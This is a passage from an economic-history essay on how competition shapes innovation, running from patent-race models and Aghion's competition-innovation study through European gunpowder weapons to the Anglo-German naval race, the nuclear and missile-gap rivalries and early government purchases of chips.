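Progress in this version is certain, so a follower cannot catch up by luck. In 1987, Christopher Harris and John Vickers analysed races in which effort makes success more likely but does not guarantee it. In these races, the leader tries harder than the follower, and both try harder when the gap between them is small.

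In the contest from earlier, the first party to win two rounds takes a prize worth P, and a unit of effort costs 1. Each party spends 0.16P on the first round. The winner of that round then spends 0.14P on the second, while the loser spends only 0.05P. If the loser wins the second round, the parties are level and each spends 0.25P on the third.

The loser of the first round spends so little because winning the second would only bring it back to an even contest, which is worth just 0.25P after costs. The leader gets P if it wins the second round and 0.25P if it loses, so it has three times as much at stake. If coin tosses decided the rounds, the loser of the first would still win the prize one time in four. Because it is discouraged from spending, it wins only one time in eight. An early success can therefore give the winner a large advantage even if it doesn't make the winner any better at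 research.

How discouraged a follower gets also depends on what else it can try. In Andrews's model in *Two Ways to the Top*, firms can choose a "crazy" kind of innovation alongside the standard one. Making the crazy kind cheaper raises the follower's effort when the gap is large but lowers it when the gap is small, because falling far behind becomes less damaging.

### Whether a leader wants to replace its own technology

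A successful firm already earns money from its technology, and a better technology may only replace that income. Kenneth Arrow argued in 1962 that this gives a monopolist less incentive to innovate than a firm in a competitive industry. *Looking for Mr. Schumpeter* (Gilbert 2006) sets out the argument and its assumptions, the most important of which is that the inventor has a perfect and permanent right to exclude imitators.

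Suppose customers buy $20-p$ units of a product at price $p$, and an invention would cut the cost per unit from 10 to 6. A monopolist earns 25 with the old method and 49 with the new one, so it should pay up to 24 for the invention. In a competitive industry, the price is already 10 and nobody makes a profit. A firm with the new method can charge just under 10, take the whole market and earn almost 40. It had no profit to give up, so it should pay up to almost that full amount. Economists call the monopolist's weaker incentive the replacement effect.

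Richard Gilbert and David Newbery replied in 1982 that a monopolist often has to worry about who gets the invention if it does not. In the example, a newcomer with the new method could charge just under 10 and leave the monopolist with nothing. Getting the invention is then worth 49 to the monopolist and 40 to the newcomer, so the monopolist should outbid the newcomer. It might do so even for an invention it never intends to use.

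Arrow assumes that a monopolist that does nothing keeps its old profit, while Gilbert and Newbery assume that it loses that profit to a rival. A leader with no serious challenger may therefore let its technology stagnate, even if it has plenty of money to reinvest, and may start spending heavily as soon as a challenger appears. Gilbert and Newbery's reply works best if the invention goes to the highest bidder. Jennifer Reinganum showed in 1983 that if nobody knows when a major invention will arrive, the incumbent may again spend less than the challenger, because it keeps earning its old profits until the invention arrives.

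Gilbert's survey finds modest evidence that better production methods are worth more to large firms, which can apply them to more output. It finds little evidence that monopoly encourages the development of new products, and some evidence that competition does. Arrow's argument doesn't apply directly to new products, since a monopolist may earn more by selling an old and a new product side by side.

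### Evidence from experiments and patents

Daniel Zizzo tested Harris and Vickers's theory by having people play a patent race in a laboratory. The results, in *Racing with uncertainty* (2001), gave it only limited support. Tied players invested more as they neared the end, but players in general invested more as they made progress, so this may have had little to do with the tie. Leaders invested more than followers only when the followers were far behind. The race also did not move closer to a monopoly as the gap widened, although the theory predicts that followers will give up.

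Later experiments fit the theory better. In *Understanding Perpetual R&D Races* (2008), a study of races that go on indefinitely, one player usually ended up with an entrenched lead, and investment was highest when the rivals were close. Kassab and Xie ran 470 races among 94 people, using the 16-point game described above. The table shows the average number of points players chose to buy per round, out of a maximum of two.

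| Player's position | Longer races | Shorter races |
|---|---|---|
| Level | 1.65 | 1.76 |
| Ahead | 1.47 | 1.54 |
| Behind | 0.84 | 0.96 |

The order is what the theory predicts, and players who started with a lead won about 95% of the time. But falling behind discouraged players much less than the theory predicts. Followers two or more points behind had no good reason to invest, yet followers on average bought nearly a point a round. Leaders also spent more than they needed to. The prize was worth only five Canadian dollars, so some people may have kept investing for fun.

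Kassab and Xie also found that players invested more after a round in which they had learned from each other. They interpret this as a sign that shared knowledge encourages research. However, players could learn from each other only if both had invested, so the result may arise partly because people who invest in one round tend to invest in the next.

The experiments' results may differ partly because progress was uncertain in Zizzo's races but certain in Kassab and Xie's. A follower who might get lucky has more reason to keep going. If this explanation is right, leads should discourage rivals less in fields where breakthroughs are hard to predict.

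*Competition and Innovation* (Aghion, Bloom and colleagues, 2005) studied 311 companies listed on the London Stock Exchange, in 17 industries, from 1973 to 1994. It measured innovation by counting patents, giving more weight to those that later patents cited more often. It measured competition by profit margins, assuming that stronger competition leaves firms with thinner margins. As competition increased, innovation first rose and then fell. Innovation peaked near the middle of the range of competition, where profit margins averaged about 5% of sales after subtracting the cost of capital.

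Their explanation combines a race between equals with discouragement. Each industry in their model has two firms, which are either level or one step apart. The research rates of a level firm, $n_0$, and of a laggard, $n_{-1}$, are:

$$n_0=\sqrt{s^2+2\Delta\pi}-s \qquad\qquad n_{-1}=\sqrt{s^2+n_0^2+2\pi}-s-n_0$$

Here $\pi$ is a leader's profit and $s$ is the rate at which a laggard catches up for free by copying. The strength of competition, $\Delta$, runs from 0.5, when level firms collude fully, to 1, when they compete away all their profits. More competition lowers the profits of level firms, so they do more research to get ahead. It also reduces what a laggard gains by catching up, so laggards do less research.

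For example, if $\pi$ is 0.25 and $s$ is 0.15, going from full collusion to full competition raises a level firm's research by 54% and lowers a laggard's by 31%. The share of time the industry has a leader rises from 63% to 77%. Discouraged laggards therefore become more common as competition increases, which eventually lowers total innovation. With these numbers, the total rises and then falls only very slightly, so even large changes in each firm's behaviour can nearly cancel out.

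Innovation can also affect competition, for instance when a successful inventor drives others out of business. To account for this, Aghion and colleagues used changes in British policy that had little obvious connection with innovation, including privatisations under Margaret Thatcher, the creation of the European single market and rulings by the competition authority. The curve barely changed. It also had the same shape when they measured innovation by research spending, but that sample was much smaller and the result was not statistically significant. Kassab and Xie report that a 2018 laboratory experiment by Aghion and other co-authors found both halves of the mechanism: stronger competition made players who were level invest more and those who were behind invest less.

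The study is less useful for understanding leads that keep growing. In its model, when a leader innovates, the laggard immediately learns the leader's previous technology and stays one step behind. Leaders therefore do no research, and the reinvestment loop can't start. The patent data also measure an industry's average output rather than how one firm responds to another.

Among the same companies, the best firm's productivity lead over the others was larger in more competitive industries. After allowing for differences between industries and years, the average gap, measured as a share of the best firm's productivity, was about 0.9 percentage points wider where profit margins were one percentage point lower. Aghion and colleagues think that competition did narrow gaps by driving the weakest firms out of business, but that firms trying to escape their competitors opened up new gaps faster.

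## Why European rulers improved gunpowder weapons faster than others

Gunpowder weapons came from China, and armies all over Eurasia learned to use them well, but by the 1700s Europeans had better ones than anybody else. Competition doesn't always produce better technology, so the rivalry among Europe's many states, which historians often give as the reason, may not fully explain this lead. Hoffman (2011), in *Prices, the military revolution, and western Europe’s comparative advantage in violence*, gives the example of French farmers, who sold in highly competitive markets but whose productivity barely grew. Military rivalry in eighteenth-century South-East Asia didn't produce much innovation either.

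Hoffman (2012) therefore asks what was unusual about European wars, and he develops his answer in the book *Why Did Europe Conquer the World?* (2015). His answer combines the two-party contest described earlier with learning by doing.

### How fighting improved the weapons

European kings and princes fought for territory, commercial advantage and glory. They had grown up expecting to win glory in war, and the rulers of the larger states risked little personally if they lost. War took 40 to 80% of the major powers' budgets, according to Hoffman. Eloranta (2016) notes in a review of Hoffman's book that even a palace like Versailles was a tiny part of the French budget.

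In Hoffman's model, each unit of effort that a ruler puts into a war brings a chance of finding an improvement, such as a quicker way to load. The model treats each chance as a random draw. Let $F(x)$ be the probability that a single draw gives an improvement of $x$ or less. If the two sides together make $Z$ units of effort, the probability that their best draw is $x$ or less is

$$F(x)^Z$$

More effort therefore tends to raise the best draw. But no draw can exceed a maximum, $a$, which depends on what people at the time know about metals, chemistry and so on.

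Suppose, for example, that every improvement between zero and $a$ is equally likely. The best draw then averages

$$a\,\frac{Z}{Z+1}$$

If $a$ is 10%, one unit of effort gives an average improvement of 5%, four units give 8%, nine give 9% and nineteen give 9.5%. Twenty units of effort in one huge war would improve the weapons by about 9.5%. The same twenty units spread over four wars would improve them by 8.3% each time, or 38% altogether, provided that each war starts from the best methods of the last. (If a few rare discoveries were far better than the rest, extra effort within a single war would be worth more than it is here.)

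In this model, rulers tax their subjects and spend the money on trying to win, and better guns are a by-product. They don't have to reinvest the proceeds of conquest, so the model is closer to the rivalry loop than to the reinvestment loop.

### Four conditions, and how Asia compares

On this account, weapons improve quickly where rulers fight often, spend heavily on fighting, rely on gunpowder and can cheaply adopt other people's innovations.

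Rulers fight often only if the prize is worth the fixed cost of an army and neither side is much stronger. Otherwise the weaker side stays out, as in the earlier contest. How much rulers spend depends on the size of the prize and how easily they can raise taxes.

Gunpowder matters because it was new and left a lot of room for improvement. People had already been refining mounted archery for many centuries. If a war could improve it by at most 1%, nine units of effort would improve it by only 0.9% on average. Finally, copying is easiest between small countries that are close together. In Caltech Magazine's *The Power of Gunpowder*, Hoffman gives the example of a ruler who imitates an enemy's better warship.

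China was at war with foreign enemies 56% of the time between 1500 and 1799, roughly as often as France or England. Without the wars against nomads, the figure drops to 3%. Hoffman argues that guns were of little use against nomads, who fought on horseback and moved fast, so China's armies learned little about gunpowder from most of their wars. Chinese taxes were also low.

The historian Tonio Andrade disputes most of this in *Garbage In, Garbage Out* (2016). He argues that Chinese armies used guns against nomads for centuries with considerable success, and that officials designed shorter, faster-firing guns for this. The 3% also leaves out wars against rebels and pirates and the long struggles between dynasties, when Chinese gunpowder weapons changed very quickly. China's size didn't prevent copying either. Officials captured Portuguese guns on the south coast in 1522 and shipped them 1,500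 miles to Beijing, where workshops were making similar ones by the next year.

According to Andrade, China's gunpowder technology equalled or surpassed Europe's until the late 1600s, apart from a lag between about 1470 and 1520. It fell far behind only from the eighteenth century, especially between about 1760 and 1839, when the Qing dynasty fought few wars.

If Andrade is right, the figure of 3% is a very poor measure of how much practice Chinese armies had with guns. He concludes that Hoffman's extra conditions may be unnecessary, because the amount of warfare alone could explain the difference. But his account is much less of a challenge to the idea of learning by doing. Chinese guns improved quickly in periods of intense war and slowly in periods of peace, as we would expect from repeated draws.

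India fought many wars in the eighteenth century, but Hoffman argues that its gunpowder weapons improved more slowly than Europe's because its rulers lacked money, since local elites obstructed higher taxes. This agrees with Roy's finding that the East India Company's rivals could not match its revenue. Andrade objects that military innovation in South Asia was rapid at the time. Hoffman and Andrade could both be right if Indian rulers quickly adopted and adapted new methods but couldn't afford to develop them on the European scale.

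The Ottoman Empire also fought often, but Hoffman counts its reliance on cavalry and war galleys and its limited ability to tax among the things that held it back, according to another review of the book (Scheidel, 2017).

### The evidence from prices and rates of fire

When gunmakers become more productive, guns get cheaper compared with the labour and materials that go into them. Hoffman uses this to estimate productivity growth from old records of prices:

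$$\ln\frac{p}{w_0}-s_1\ln\frac{w_1}{w_0}-\dots-s_n\ln\frac{w_n}{w_0}=k-bt+u$$

Here $p$ is the price of the weapon, $w_0$ is the wage of a skilled worker, and $w_1$ to $w_n$ are the prices of other inputs such as iron and wood. Each $s$ is an input's share of the total cost, $k$ is a constant, $t$ is the year and $u$ is the error. The number of interest is $b$, the yearly growth in productivity.

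As a check, Hoffman also compares weapons with civilian goods that needed similar materials and skills, using spades for England and the nails that held laths for France.

| Weapon | Period | Yearly productivity growth, from input costs | Yearly productivity growth, from spades or nails |
|---|---|---|---|
| French artillery | 1463–1785 | 0.6% | 0.7% |
| French muskets | 1475–1792 | 0.1% | 0.4% |
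| English artillery | 1382–1439 | 1.4% | 2.4% |
| English muskets | 1620–1678 | 0.6% | 1.6% |
| English pistols | 1556–1706 | 0.8% | 1.1% |

Productivity in large parts of a pre-industrial economy usually grew by 0.1% a year or less. Growth of 0.6% a year over the 322 years covered by the French artillery prices would cut the cost of a cannon, relative to the cost of its inputs, to about a seventh.

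The data are limited. The second estimate for English muskets rests on seven prices, and neither estimate for French muskets is clearly different from zero. French foundries also switched from bronze to cast iron in the seventeenth century, and iron cost a quarter to a third as much per kilogram. Hoffman's French cannon prices are per kilogram, which exaggerates the saving because an iron gun had to be heavier to avoid exploding. Even so, an iron gun cost only one-third to two-thirds as much as its bronze equivalent.

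The records probably also miss some progress because prices tend to appear only after a weapon has been around for a while, and makers learn fastest in the early years. Frankfurt's records, however, do cover its first handguns, and they imply that productivity grew by 3% a year from 1399 to 1431, faster than in British cotton textiles during the Industrial Revolution. Metalworkers had learned to use less copper, which must have made them nervous because early cannon often blew up and maimed their gunners.

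Prices also don't reflect improvements in how well a gun works. Around 1600, French infantry had about 40 handguns for every 100 men, and the rest carried pikes. Each gun fired about once a minute and misfired half the time, so the average was 0.2 successful shots a minute per man. By 1750, every man had a flintlock that fired three times a minute and misfired a third of the time, so the average was two successful shots a minute per man.

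That is a tenfold increase, although Hoffman's 2012 article says only that it was sixfold or more. The flintlock mechanism accounted for about 13% of the increase. Most of the rest came from ramrods and paper cartridges, which made loading faster, and from the bayonet, which let an infantryman with a gun also do a pikeman's job.

It is much harder to show that Asian weapons improved more slowly. Relative to food prices, muskets in China in 1619 and 1630 cost three to nine times as much as in France or England. But these are only two prices, and Andrade points out that both come from one official in northern China at a time when war had made guns scarce. Muskets from workshops in the southern provinces may well have been cheaper.

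The movement of experts is better evidence of Europe's lead. European gunfounders and officers sold their skills abroad, from the Ottoman Empire to East Asia, while few foreign experts came to Europe to do the same. In 1572 Venetian founders decided that Ottoman cannon captured at the battle of Lepanto weren't worth reusing, and melted them down.

In seventeenth-century China, emperors asked Jesuit missionaries to help make better artillery. The Jesuits said they knew about cannon only from books, and Chinese craftsmen, who were probably as good as any in Europe, did the casting. The missionaries could add information about how to design and test a gun, much of which Europeans had acquired in their own wars. This kind of evidence shows who was ahead but not by how much. Gábor Ágoston, a historian of the Ottoman arms industry, thinks Europe's technological advantage over the Ottomans was minimal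 until the late seventeenth century.

### Why no European ruler pulled away

After each war, European rulers copied the winner's weapons, tactics and organisation, and the next round began from there.

In the earlier example, suppose that two rulers each make five units of effort per war. Afterwards both adopt the best of their ten draws, which improves their weapons by 9.1% on average. After ten such wars, each ruler's weapons are about 2.4 times as effective as they were at the start, even though neither ruler ever had a lasting lead over the other. A third ruler elsewhere, who started at the same level but fought only one such war in the same period, would have improved by 9.1%. The two rivals' weapons would be more than twice as effective as the third ruler's.

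Copying also helped to keep the wars going. Without it, the luckier ruler would come out of the first war with an average improvement of 9.1%, against 7.6% for the other. After a few lucky wars in a row, the gap could be large enough to discourage the weaker side from fighting, and the learning would stop. When copying lets both sides improve equally, each keeps the same chance of winning and the same reason to spend.

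So spending in the model stays the same from war to war, even as the weapons get better, unless the prize changes or it becomes harder or easier to raise taxes.

### Complete victory in Japan and China

In the sixteenth century, Japan had many warlords of comparable strength who used guns skillfully. Hoffman credits them with discovering volley fire, in which rows of musketeers take turns shooting and reloading, about twenty years before western Europeans did. (Andrade finds clear descriptions of it in a Chinese general's writings from 1560.) In 1603 Tokugawa Ieyasu became shogun, or military ruler, of a unified country. Japan was at peace for most of his family's rule, which lasted until 1868, and its gunpowder weapons soon fell behind Europe's.

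The Tokugawa stopped putting their revenue into better gunpowder weapons because they no longer had an opponent worth outspending. They still had the money to continue, with far more land and revenue than any single warlord before them.

Andrade's history of China adds a second case, which is especially useful because Andrade is a critic. By 1760 the Qing dynasty controlled more territory than any earlier Chinese dynasty and had no serious external enemy. Its military technology stagnated until Britain attacked in 1839. In both countries, rulers won complete victory at home but were later weak against outsiders who had kept fighting one another.

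People who lived in peace were not worse off for it. Hoffman thinks the damage from Europe's wars outweighed the economic benefit of its productive arms industry.

No ruler conquered all of Europe after the fall of Rome, and historians disagree about why. Hoffman gives a political explanation, that centuries of fighting had produced elites who prized war and that the papacy worked to prevent a new empire. Scheidel thinks this gives too little weight to geography. Western Europe was better shielded from the Eurasian steppe than the other regions Hoffman discusses, so nomads were less likely to conquer it, and its rulers had less need to build a large empire to keep them out. If Scheidel is right, Europe's long contest owed more to its location than to what its rulers believed or did.

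### What the model leaves out

The model assumes that rulers weigh the costs and benefits of war. Daudin (2016) finds this an odd way to treat violent, glory-seeking men, and considers the formal model more a distraction than a support. He also notes that the model has Ottoman and European rulers fighting for the same prize, although Hoffman says elsewhere that European monarchs valued glory especially highly. Heath (2018) adds that such a model is better at explaining why a pattern continues than why it changes.

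The contest model also leaves out borrowing. Each unit of effort has a cost, but it makes no difference whether taxes or loans pay for it. Eloranta argues that the Dutch and British method of borrowing from their own merchants at low interest gave Europe a huge advantage by the end of the eighteenth century. Hoffman seems to have moved some way towards this view, since he and Eloranta, in *Cliometric Approaches to War*, count fiscal innovation as a key part of how Europe gained its military advantage.

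The claim that better weapons led to world conquest is weaker than the account of how the weapons improved. Europeans controlled about 35% of the world's land by 1800 and 84% by 1914, but most of what they had taken overseas by 1800 was in the Americas, where disease had killed much of the population. Sharman (2018), in *Myths of military revolution*, objects that European expeditions overseas lacked the features that defined the military revolution in Europe. Pizarro, for instance, defeated the Inca mainly with swords and lances.

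Hoffman replies by defining "gunpowder technology" very broadly, to include fortresses, discipline, supply and the older cutting weapons that armies still used alongside guns. This is a reasonable description of how armies fought, but the price data cover only guns and powder. And because the definition includes everything that made victory more likely, it is hard to imagine a conquest that would count against the theory.

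Learning by doing also doesn't describe progress well after 1815. European states fought one another much less over the following century, but their weapons kept improving. Hoffman models this period separately, with progress coming from research. Daudin writes that war was no longer necessary for technical progress in fighting. Governments could now gain or lose a lead in peacetime, depending on how much they spent on new designs.

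## Battleships, nuclear weapons and missiles from 1906 to the 1960s

In February 1906, during peacetime, Britain launched HMS *Dreadnought*, a battleship that made every other battleship seem outdated, including Britain's own. Over the next sixty years, governments spent heavily on new weapons because of what they thought their rivals were building. They were often wrong, and the spending didn't always widen their lead.

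### Britain and Germany after HMS Dreadnought

*Dreadnought* had ten heavy guns where earlier battleships usually had four, and its steam turbines made it faster. According to World History Encyclopedia's *The Anglo-German Arms Race*, Britain built it in just 12 months.

The new design reduced the value of Britain's large stock of older ships. Suppose Britain had 40 old battleships and Germany 20, and one new ship was worth three old ones. Germany would have needed 20 more old ships to draw level, but only seven new ones if Britain built none. This resembles Arrow's replacement effect. Britain went ahead partly because it expected other navies to build similar ships soon, which would have devalued its old fleet anyway.

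Admiral Alfred von Tirpitz had been expanding the German navy since 1898. He wanted two large warships for every three British ones, which he thought would be enough to make Britain accept Germany as an equal world power (Bönker, 2015, *Naval Race between Germany and Great Britain, 1898-1912*). Germany adopted the new type of ship in a 1906 naval law, at a rate of three large ships a year, and a 1908 law raised the rate to four. Britain's navy minister told Parliament that the two laws had raised Germany's planned naval spending for 1908 to 1917 from an average of £11.3 million a year to £20.4 million (Hansard, 1911).

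The yearly figures below come from History Learning's *The Naval Race 1906 to 1914* and correspond roughly to launches of dreadnought battleships.

| Year | New British ships | New German ships | British total | German total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1906 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 1907 | 3 | 0 | 4 | 0 |
| 1908 | 2 | 4 | 6 | 4 |
| 1909 | 2 | 3 | 8 | 7 |
| 1910 | 3 | 1 | 11 | 8 |
| 1911 | 5 | 3 | 16 | 11 |
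| 1912 | 3 | 2 | 19 | 13 |

Britain's head start had almost gone by 1909. The totals make its position look worse than it was, because they leave out battle cruisers, which were faster ships with similar guns and thinner armour. Britain had launched three in 1907.

Early in 1909 British leaders also began to suspect that Germany was secretly building ahead of its published schedule. *Dreadnought* (Ross, 2004) describes the alarm when people realised that Germany would be building ten dreadnoughts against the eight Britain had ordered. The cabinet had been arguing over whether to order four new ships or six, but ordered eight after a public campaign with the slogan "We want eight, and we won't wait". Germany had placed some contracts early, but it didn't finish its ships any sooner.

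The race clearly raised German spending. Whether it raised British spending depends on the starting year. World History Encyclopedia reports that British naval spending rose from £31.5 million to £50 million a year. But according to Hansard, net spending was £39.6 million in 1904–05 and £39.3 million in 1910–11, so it did not rise over those six years. Britain had saved money in between by scrapping old ships and cutting its building programme. In 1904 it had also been spending with France and Russia in mind, and Bönker notes that many historians of the Royal Navy now think Germany mattered less to British policy than older accounts suggest.

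From 1908 to 1911 Germany spent £29.4 million on new ships, 85% of what Britain spent. But Britain found it easier to raise more money. In 1909 its government proposed new taxes on high incomes and land, and pushed them through despite a constitutional crisis. That same year the German parliament rejected a proposed inheritance tax, and the chancellor resigned.

Germany also had to prepare to fight France and Russia on land. A growing number of critics wanted to put the army first again, and in 1913 Germany passed its largest peacetime army expansion up to then. Brose (2014), in *Arms Race prior to 1914, Armament Policy*, counts German fear of Russian armaments among the main causes of the war that followed.

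When that war began, Britain had 45 dreadnoughts and battle cruisers in service or under construction. Germany had 26, or 58% of the British number, short of Tirpitz's target of two thirds. This looks like the discouragement effect, but it worked slowly. Observers in both countries could see almost from the start that Britain would win the race, yet German navy leaders were still unwilling to admit it in 1914. Shipbuilders and nationalist voters also gave politicians other reasons to keep ordering ships.

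Britain stayed ahead because it could keep paying for new battleships. They protected trade and the empire, but a larger lead brought in hardly any extra revenue. The lead therefore did little to fund further building, and Britain had to spend more each year to keep it.

### The atomic bomb and the American monopoly

In December 1938, chemists in Berlin found that uranium atoms could split. Physicists who had fled Europe feared that Germany would use the discovery to build a bomb, and their fear helped persuade the American government to start what became the Manhattan Project. The project cost about $2 billion.

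The German programme was far behind. By 1942 the German army had concluded that a bomb would not be ready in time to affect the war, and German scientists never got a reactor to sustain a chain reaction. In November 1944, American investigators found papers in Strasbourg that showed how little progress Germany had made. Joseph Rotblat was the only scientist who left the American project because the German threat had disappeared. The others carried on. By then the factories were largely built, the United States was still fighting Japan, and some officials were already thinking about how the bomb would affect relations with the Soviet Union. The first test took place in July 1945, two months after Germany surrendered.

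The United States was the only country with nuclear weapons until August 1949. The monopoly was less useful than it sounds, because the country had very few bombs for most of that time. The Department of Energy (1993) released the totals after the Cold War.

| Year | American nuclear weapons |
|---|---|
| 1945 | 2 |
| 1946 | 9 |
| 1947 | 13 |
| 1948 | 50 |
| 1949 | 170 |
| 1950 | 299 |
| 1951 | 438 |
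| 1952 | 841 |

In April 1947 none of America's atomic bombs was fully assembled. Assembling one took a large team of specialists about two days, and in 1948 the air force had only about thirty bombers that could carry one. Few Americans knew this. The Federation of American Scientists' *U.S. Nuclear Stockpile Secrecy* (2010) reproduces a 1949 speech in which Senator Brien McMahon, who had written the law on atomic energy, complained that almost nobody could say whether the country had five bombs or five hundred.

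Even a large attack might not have won a war. In May 1949 a committee of American officers studied a plan to drop 133 atomic bombs on 70 Soviet cities. The committee concluded that the attack would cut Soviet industrial capacity by 30 to 40%, but would not by itself force a surrender or stop the Soviet army from advancing into western Europe.

Stalin gave the Soviet bomb the highest priority in August 1945. His scientists had help from spies, including Klaus Fuchs, a physicist who had worked at Los Alamos, the American weapons laboratory. The first Soviet bomb, tested in 1949, was a close copy of the one dropped on Nagasaki. Historians often estimate that spying saved the Soviet Union a year or two, but it still had to build the uranium mines, reactors and factories, which took most of the effort. American intelligence had thought that 1953 was the most likely date for a Soviet bomb, so this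 time the United States underestimated its rival.

Some people argued that the United States should use its nuclear monopoly before it disappeared. The philosopher Bertrand Russell wanted the country to threaten war to make the Soviet Union accept international control of atomic energy. The mathematician John von Neumann favoured an early attack. They reasoned that if war was likely anyway, it would be less terrible while only one side had the bomb. The argument is strongest if the leading country is sure that its lead will shrink and that the rival can't be deterred later.

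The second assumption seems to have been wrong, since the two countries never fought a nuclear war. In April 1950 NSC-68, a report to President Truman, rejected a preventive war because a nuclear attack probably would not force a surrender, Soviet troops might overrun western Europe, and many Americans would find such a war morally repugnant. It is hard to tell how much each reason mattered. The shortage of bombs can explain restraint in 1947, but it explains much less by 1952, when the United States had 841 weapons and the Soviet Union had perhaps 50 and no good way to deliver them to America. The American advantage, measured by what each side could do to the other, was probably greatest a few years after the monopoly ended.

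### The hydrogen bomb and the Korean War

The Soviet test started another round of the rivalry loop. President Truman's scientific advisers recommended against a crash programme to build a hydrogen bomb, which could be hundreds of times as powerful as the first atomic bombs. Truman decided to go ahead in January 1950, largely because the Soviet Union might build one first. The United States tested a hydrogen device in November 1952. The Soviet Union tested a smaller bomb with some hydrogen fuel nine months later and a full hydrogen bomb in 1955. The American lead in hydrogen bombs lasted about three years, slightly less than its lead in atomic bombs.

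American military spending also jumped. Truman had planned a defence budget of about $13.5 billion for the year beginning in July 1950, but Congress eventually voted about $48 billion. *Federal Policy and the Development of Semiconductors, Computer Hardware, and Computer Software* (Mowery, 2011) attributes the growth to both the Soviet bomb and the Korean War, which began in June 1950.

The timing suggests that the Korean War mattered more than the Soviet bomb. Sales by American aircraft and missile makers rose from $2.2 billion in 1949 to $3.1 billion in 1950, then doubled in 1951 and reached $12.5 billion in 1953, according to the Aerospace Industries Association's *Aerospace Facts and Figures* (1964). Sales had already risen by about half between 1948 and 1949, when hardly anyone expected a Soviet bomb so soon. NSC-68 had called for a large military build-up before the war, but Truman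 had not approved the money for it.

### The missile gap

In August 1957 the Soviet Union announced that it had tested an intercontinental ballistic missile (ICBM), a rocket that could carry a nuclear warhead to the United States. In October it launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite. Many Americans concluded that the Soviet Union was ahead in missiles and would soon have far more of them. Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev encouraged this belief by claiming in February 1959 that his country had organised mass production of ICBMs.

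The table lists American estimates of how many ICBMs the Soviet Union would have ready to launch in mid-1961. The first row comes from the CIA's *History of the 'Missile Gap'* (1970), and the 1960 forecasts by separate agencies come from *Briefing Notes re Soviet Capabilities for Long Range Attack* (1961). The rest come from *Closing the Missile Gap* (1975), by the CIA historians Parkinson and Potter.

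| Date of estimate | Soviet ICBMs expected in mid-1961 |
|---|---|
| December 1957 | 500, at some point between mid-1960 and mid-1961 |
| February 1960 | 140 to 200 |
| August 1960 | 50 (Army and Navy), 150 (CIA), 200 (Air Force) |
| June 1961 | 50 to 100 |
| September 1961 | 10 to 25, as the current number |
| Later analysis | 4 |

The analysts knew a good deal about the missile itself because they could monitor test flights. They assumed that a country with a reliable missile would deploy it widely. But the Soviet missile was huge and used fuel that couldn't stay in the tanks for long, so Soviet leaders deployed only a few and waited for a smaller model.

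One clue came in 1959, when a panel of American experts noticed that the Soviet Union had carried out 15 tests in a period when they had expected at least 20. CIA analysts also calculated that a large deployment might need up to 500,000 construction workers, and they saw no sign of such a deployment. But American spy planes had not photographed large parts of the country, so the evidence could have been there. In May 1960 the Soviet Union shot down a U-2 spy plane that was due to photograph two suspected missile sites, and the flights stopped.

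Each armed service also tended to prefer the estimate that suited it. The Air Force, which operated American ICBMs, gave high numbers, and the Army and Navy gave lower ones, though every agency's forecast was too high. Parkinson and Potter write that the 36 dissenting footnotes in the August 1960 estimate supported the services' short-term interests, but that doesn't mean anyone was lying.

Satellite photographs settled most of the argument. The first usable ones arrived in August 1960, and by the following summer they showed that the Soviet Union was only starting to build its launch sites. Oleg Penkovsky, a Soviet colonel spying for the West, also reported that Khrushchev was bluffing. The Air Force still disagreed in September 1961, estimating that the Soviet Union had had about 50 launchers in the middle of that year. The State Department's *National Intelligence Estimate, NIE 11–8/1–61*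 (1961) gives four reasons for the Air Force's view, one of which is that the Soviet Union's aggressive foreign policy indicated a substantial missile force. Khrushchev may have been aggressive partly to hide how few missiles he had.

### What the error did to spending

American missile sales rose from $3.0 billion in 1957 to $5.8 billion in 1960, but the Aerospace Industries Association's figures show that they had grown faster, in percentage terms, before Sputnik. They rose by 37% in 1957, 33% in 1958 and 25% in 1959. Aircraft sales fell at the same time, and the industry's total sales rose by only 9% between 1957 and 1960. Fear of a missile gap probably helped to keep missile spending growing, but it affected the industry's total sales far less than the Korean War had.

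John F. Kennedy used the missile gap in his 1960 presidential campaign. His defence secretary, Robert McNamara, said it took him about three weeks in office to learn that the gap was in America's favour. In WGBH's *Robert McNamara gaining defense expertise*, he recalls that the United States had about 6,000 strategic nuclear warheads and the Soviet Union about 300. He was speaking many years later and may have remembered the situation as clearer than it was, since the official estimate of Soviet missiles remained too high until September 1961.

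The build-up went on after the correction. In the National Security Archive's *Interview with Robert McNamara*, McNamara says that the head of the bomber and missile force wanted 10,000 Minuteman missiles, that the Air Force's leadership cut this to 3,000, and that he himself recommended 1,000. He based this number on estimates of how many missiles the Soviet Union could build in seven years and how many the United States would need to retaliate after a surprise attack. The Soviet Union built fewer than it could have, so the United States ended up with more than it needed.

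McNamara thought that this excess provoked the Soviet Union into a massive build-up. He was probably only partly right. Soviet engineers must have been designing the smaller missile by 1958, before the United States had deployed a single Minuteman, so some increase was coming anyway, though the American build-up may have affected its size. Soviet launchers rose from 4 in mid-1961 to 91 two years later. A Draft Memorandum From Secretary of Defense McNamara to President Johnson predicted 600 to 700 for the 1968 fiscal year, while the intelligence estimate was 514 to 582. The number passed 800 in 1968, so after years of overestimating the Soviet force, American analysts had begun to underestimate it.

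The American lead in warheads was enormous in 1961, but it was not decisive in Bostrom's sense. Some officers wanted a plan to destroy the Soviet nuclear forces in a first strike, but McNamara rejected it because even a few surviving Soviet weapons could kill an unacceptable number of Americans. A ratio of 20 to 1 would be overwhelming in a battle between fleets, but the weaker side in a nuclear war needs only enough surviving weapons to destroy some cities.

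### How missiles and spacecraft helped start the chip industry

Some of the money did help create a lasting lead in integrated circuits, or chips, which had many uses besides weapons. A chip combines several electronic components on one piece of material. Jack Kilby of the American company Texas Instruments invented one in 1958. Early chips were slow and expensive, but they were small and used little power, which mattered a lot inside a rocket. The historian Leslie Berlin, in FedTech's *How Government Helped Spur Microchip Industry* (2018), says that the Defense Department was "willing to pay almost anything for a lightweight, reliable circuit".

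The computers that guided the Apollo spacecraft to the Moon used 200,000 chips at $20 to $30 each, according to the Computer History Museum's *1962*. That is $4 million to $6 million, at least as much as the American market for chips in 1962. By 1965 the Minuteman II missile program had become the largest buyer. Mowery's figures show how quickly other customers followed. The last two columns are calculated from his totals and percentages.

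| Year | American chip sales | Government share | Government purchases | Other purchases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1962 | $4 million | 100% | $4 million | $0 |
| 1965 | $79 million | 55% | $43 million | $36 million |
| 1969 | $413 million | 36% | $149 million | $264 million |
| 1974 | $1,204 million | 20% | $241 million | $963 million |
| 1978 | $2,080 million | 10% | $208 million | $1,872 million |

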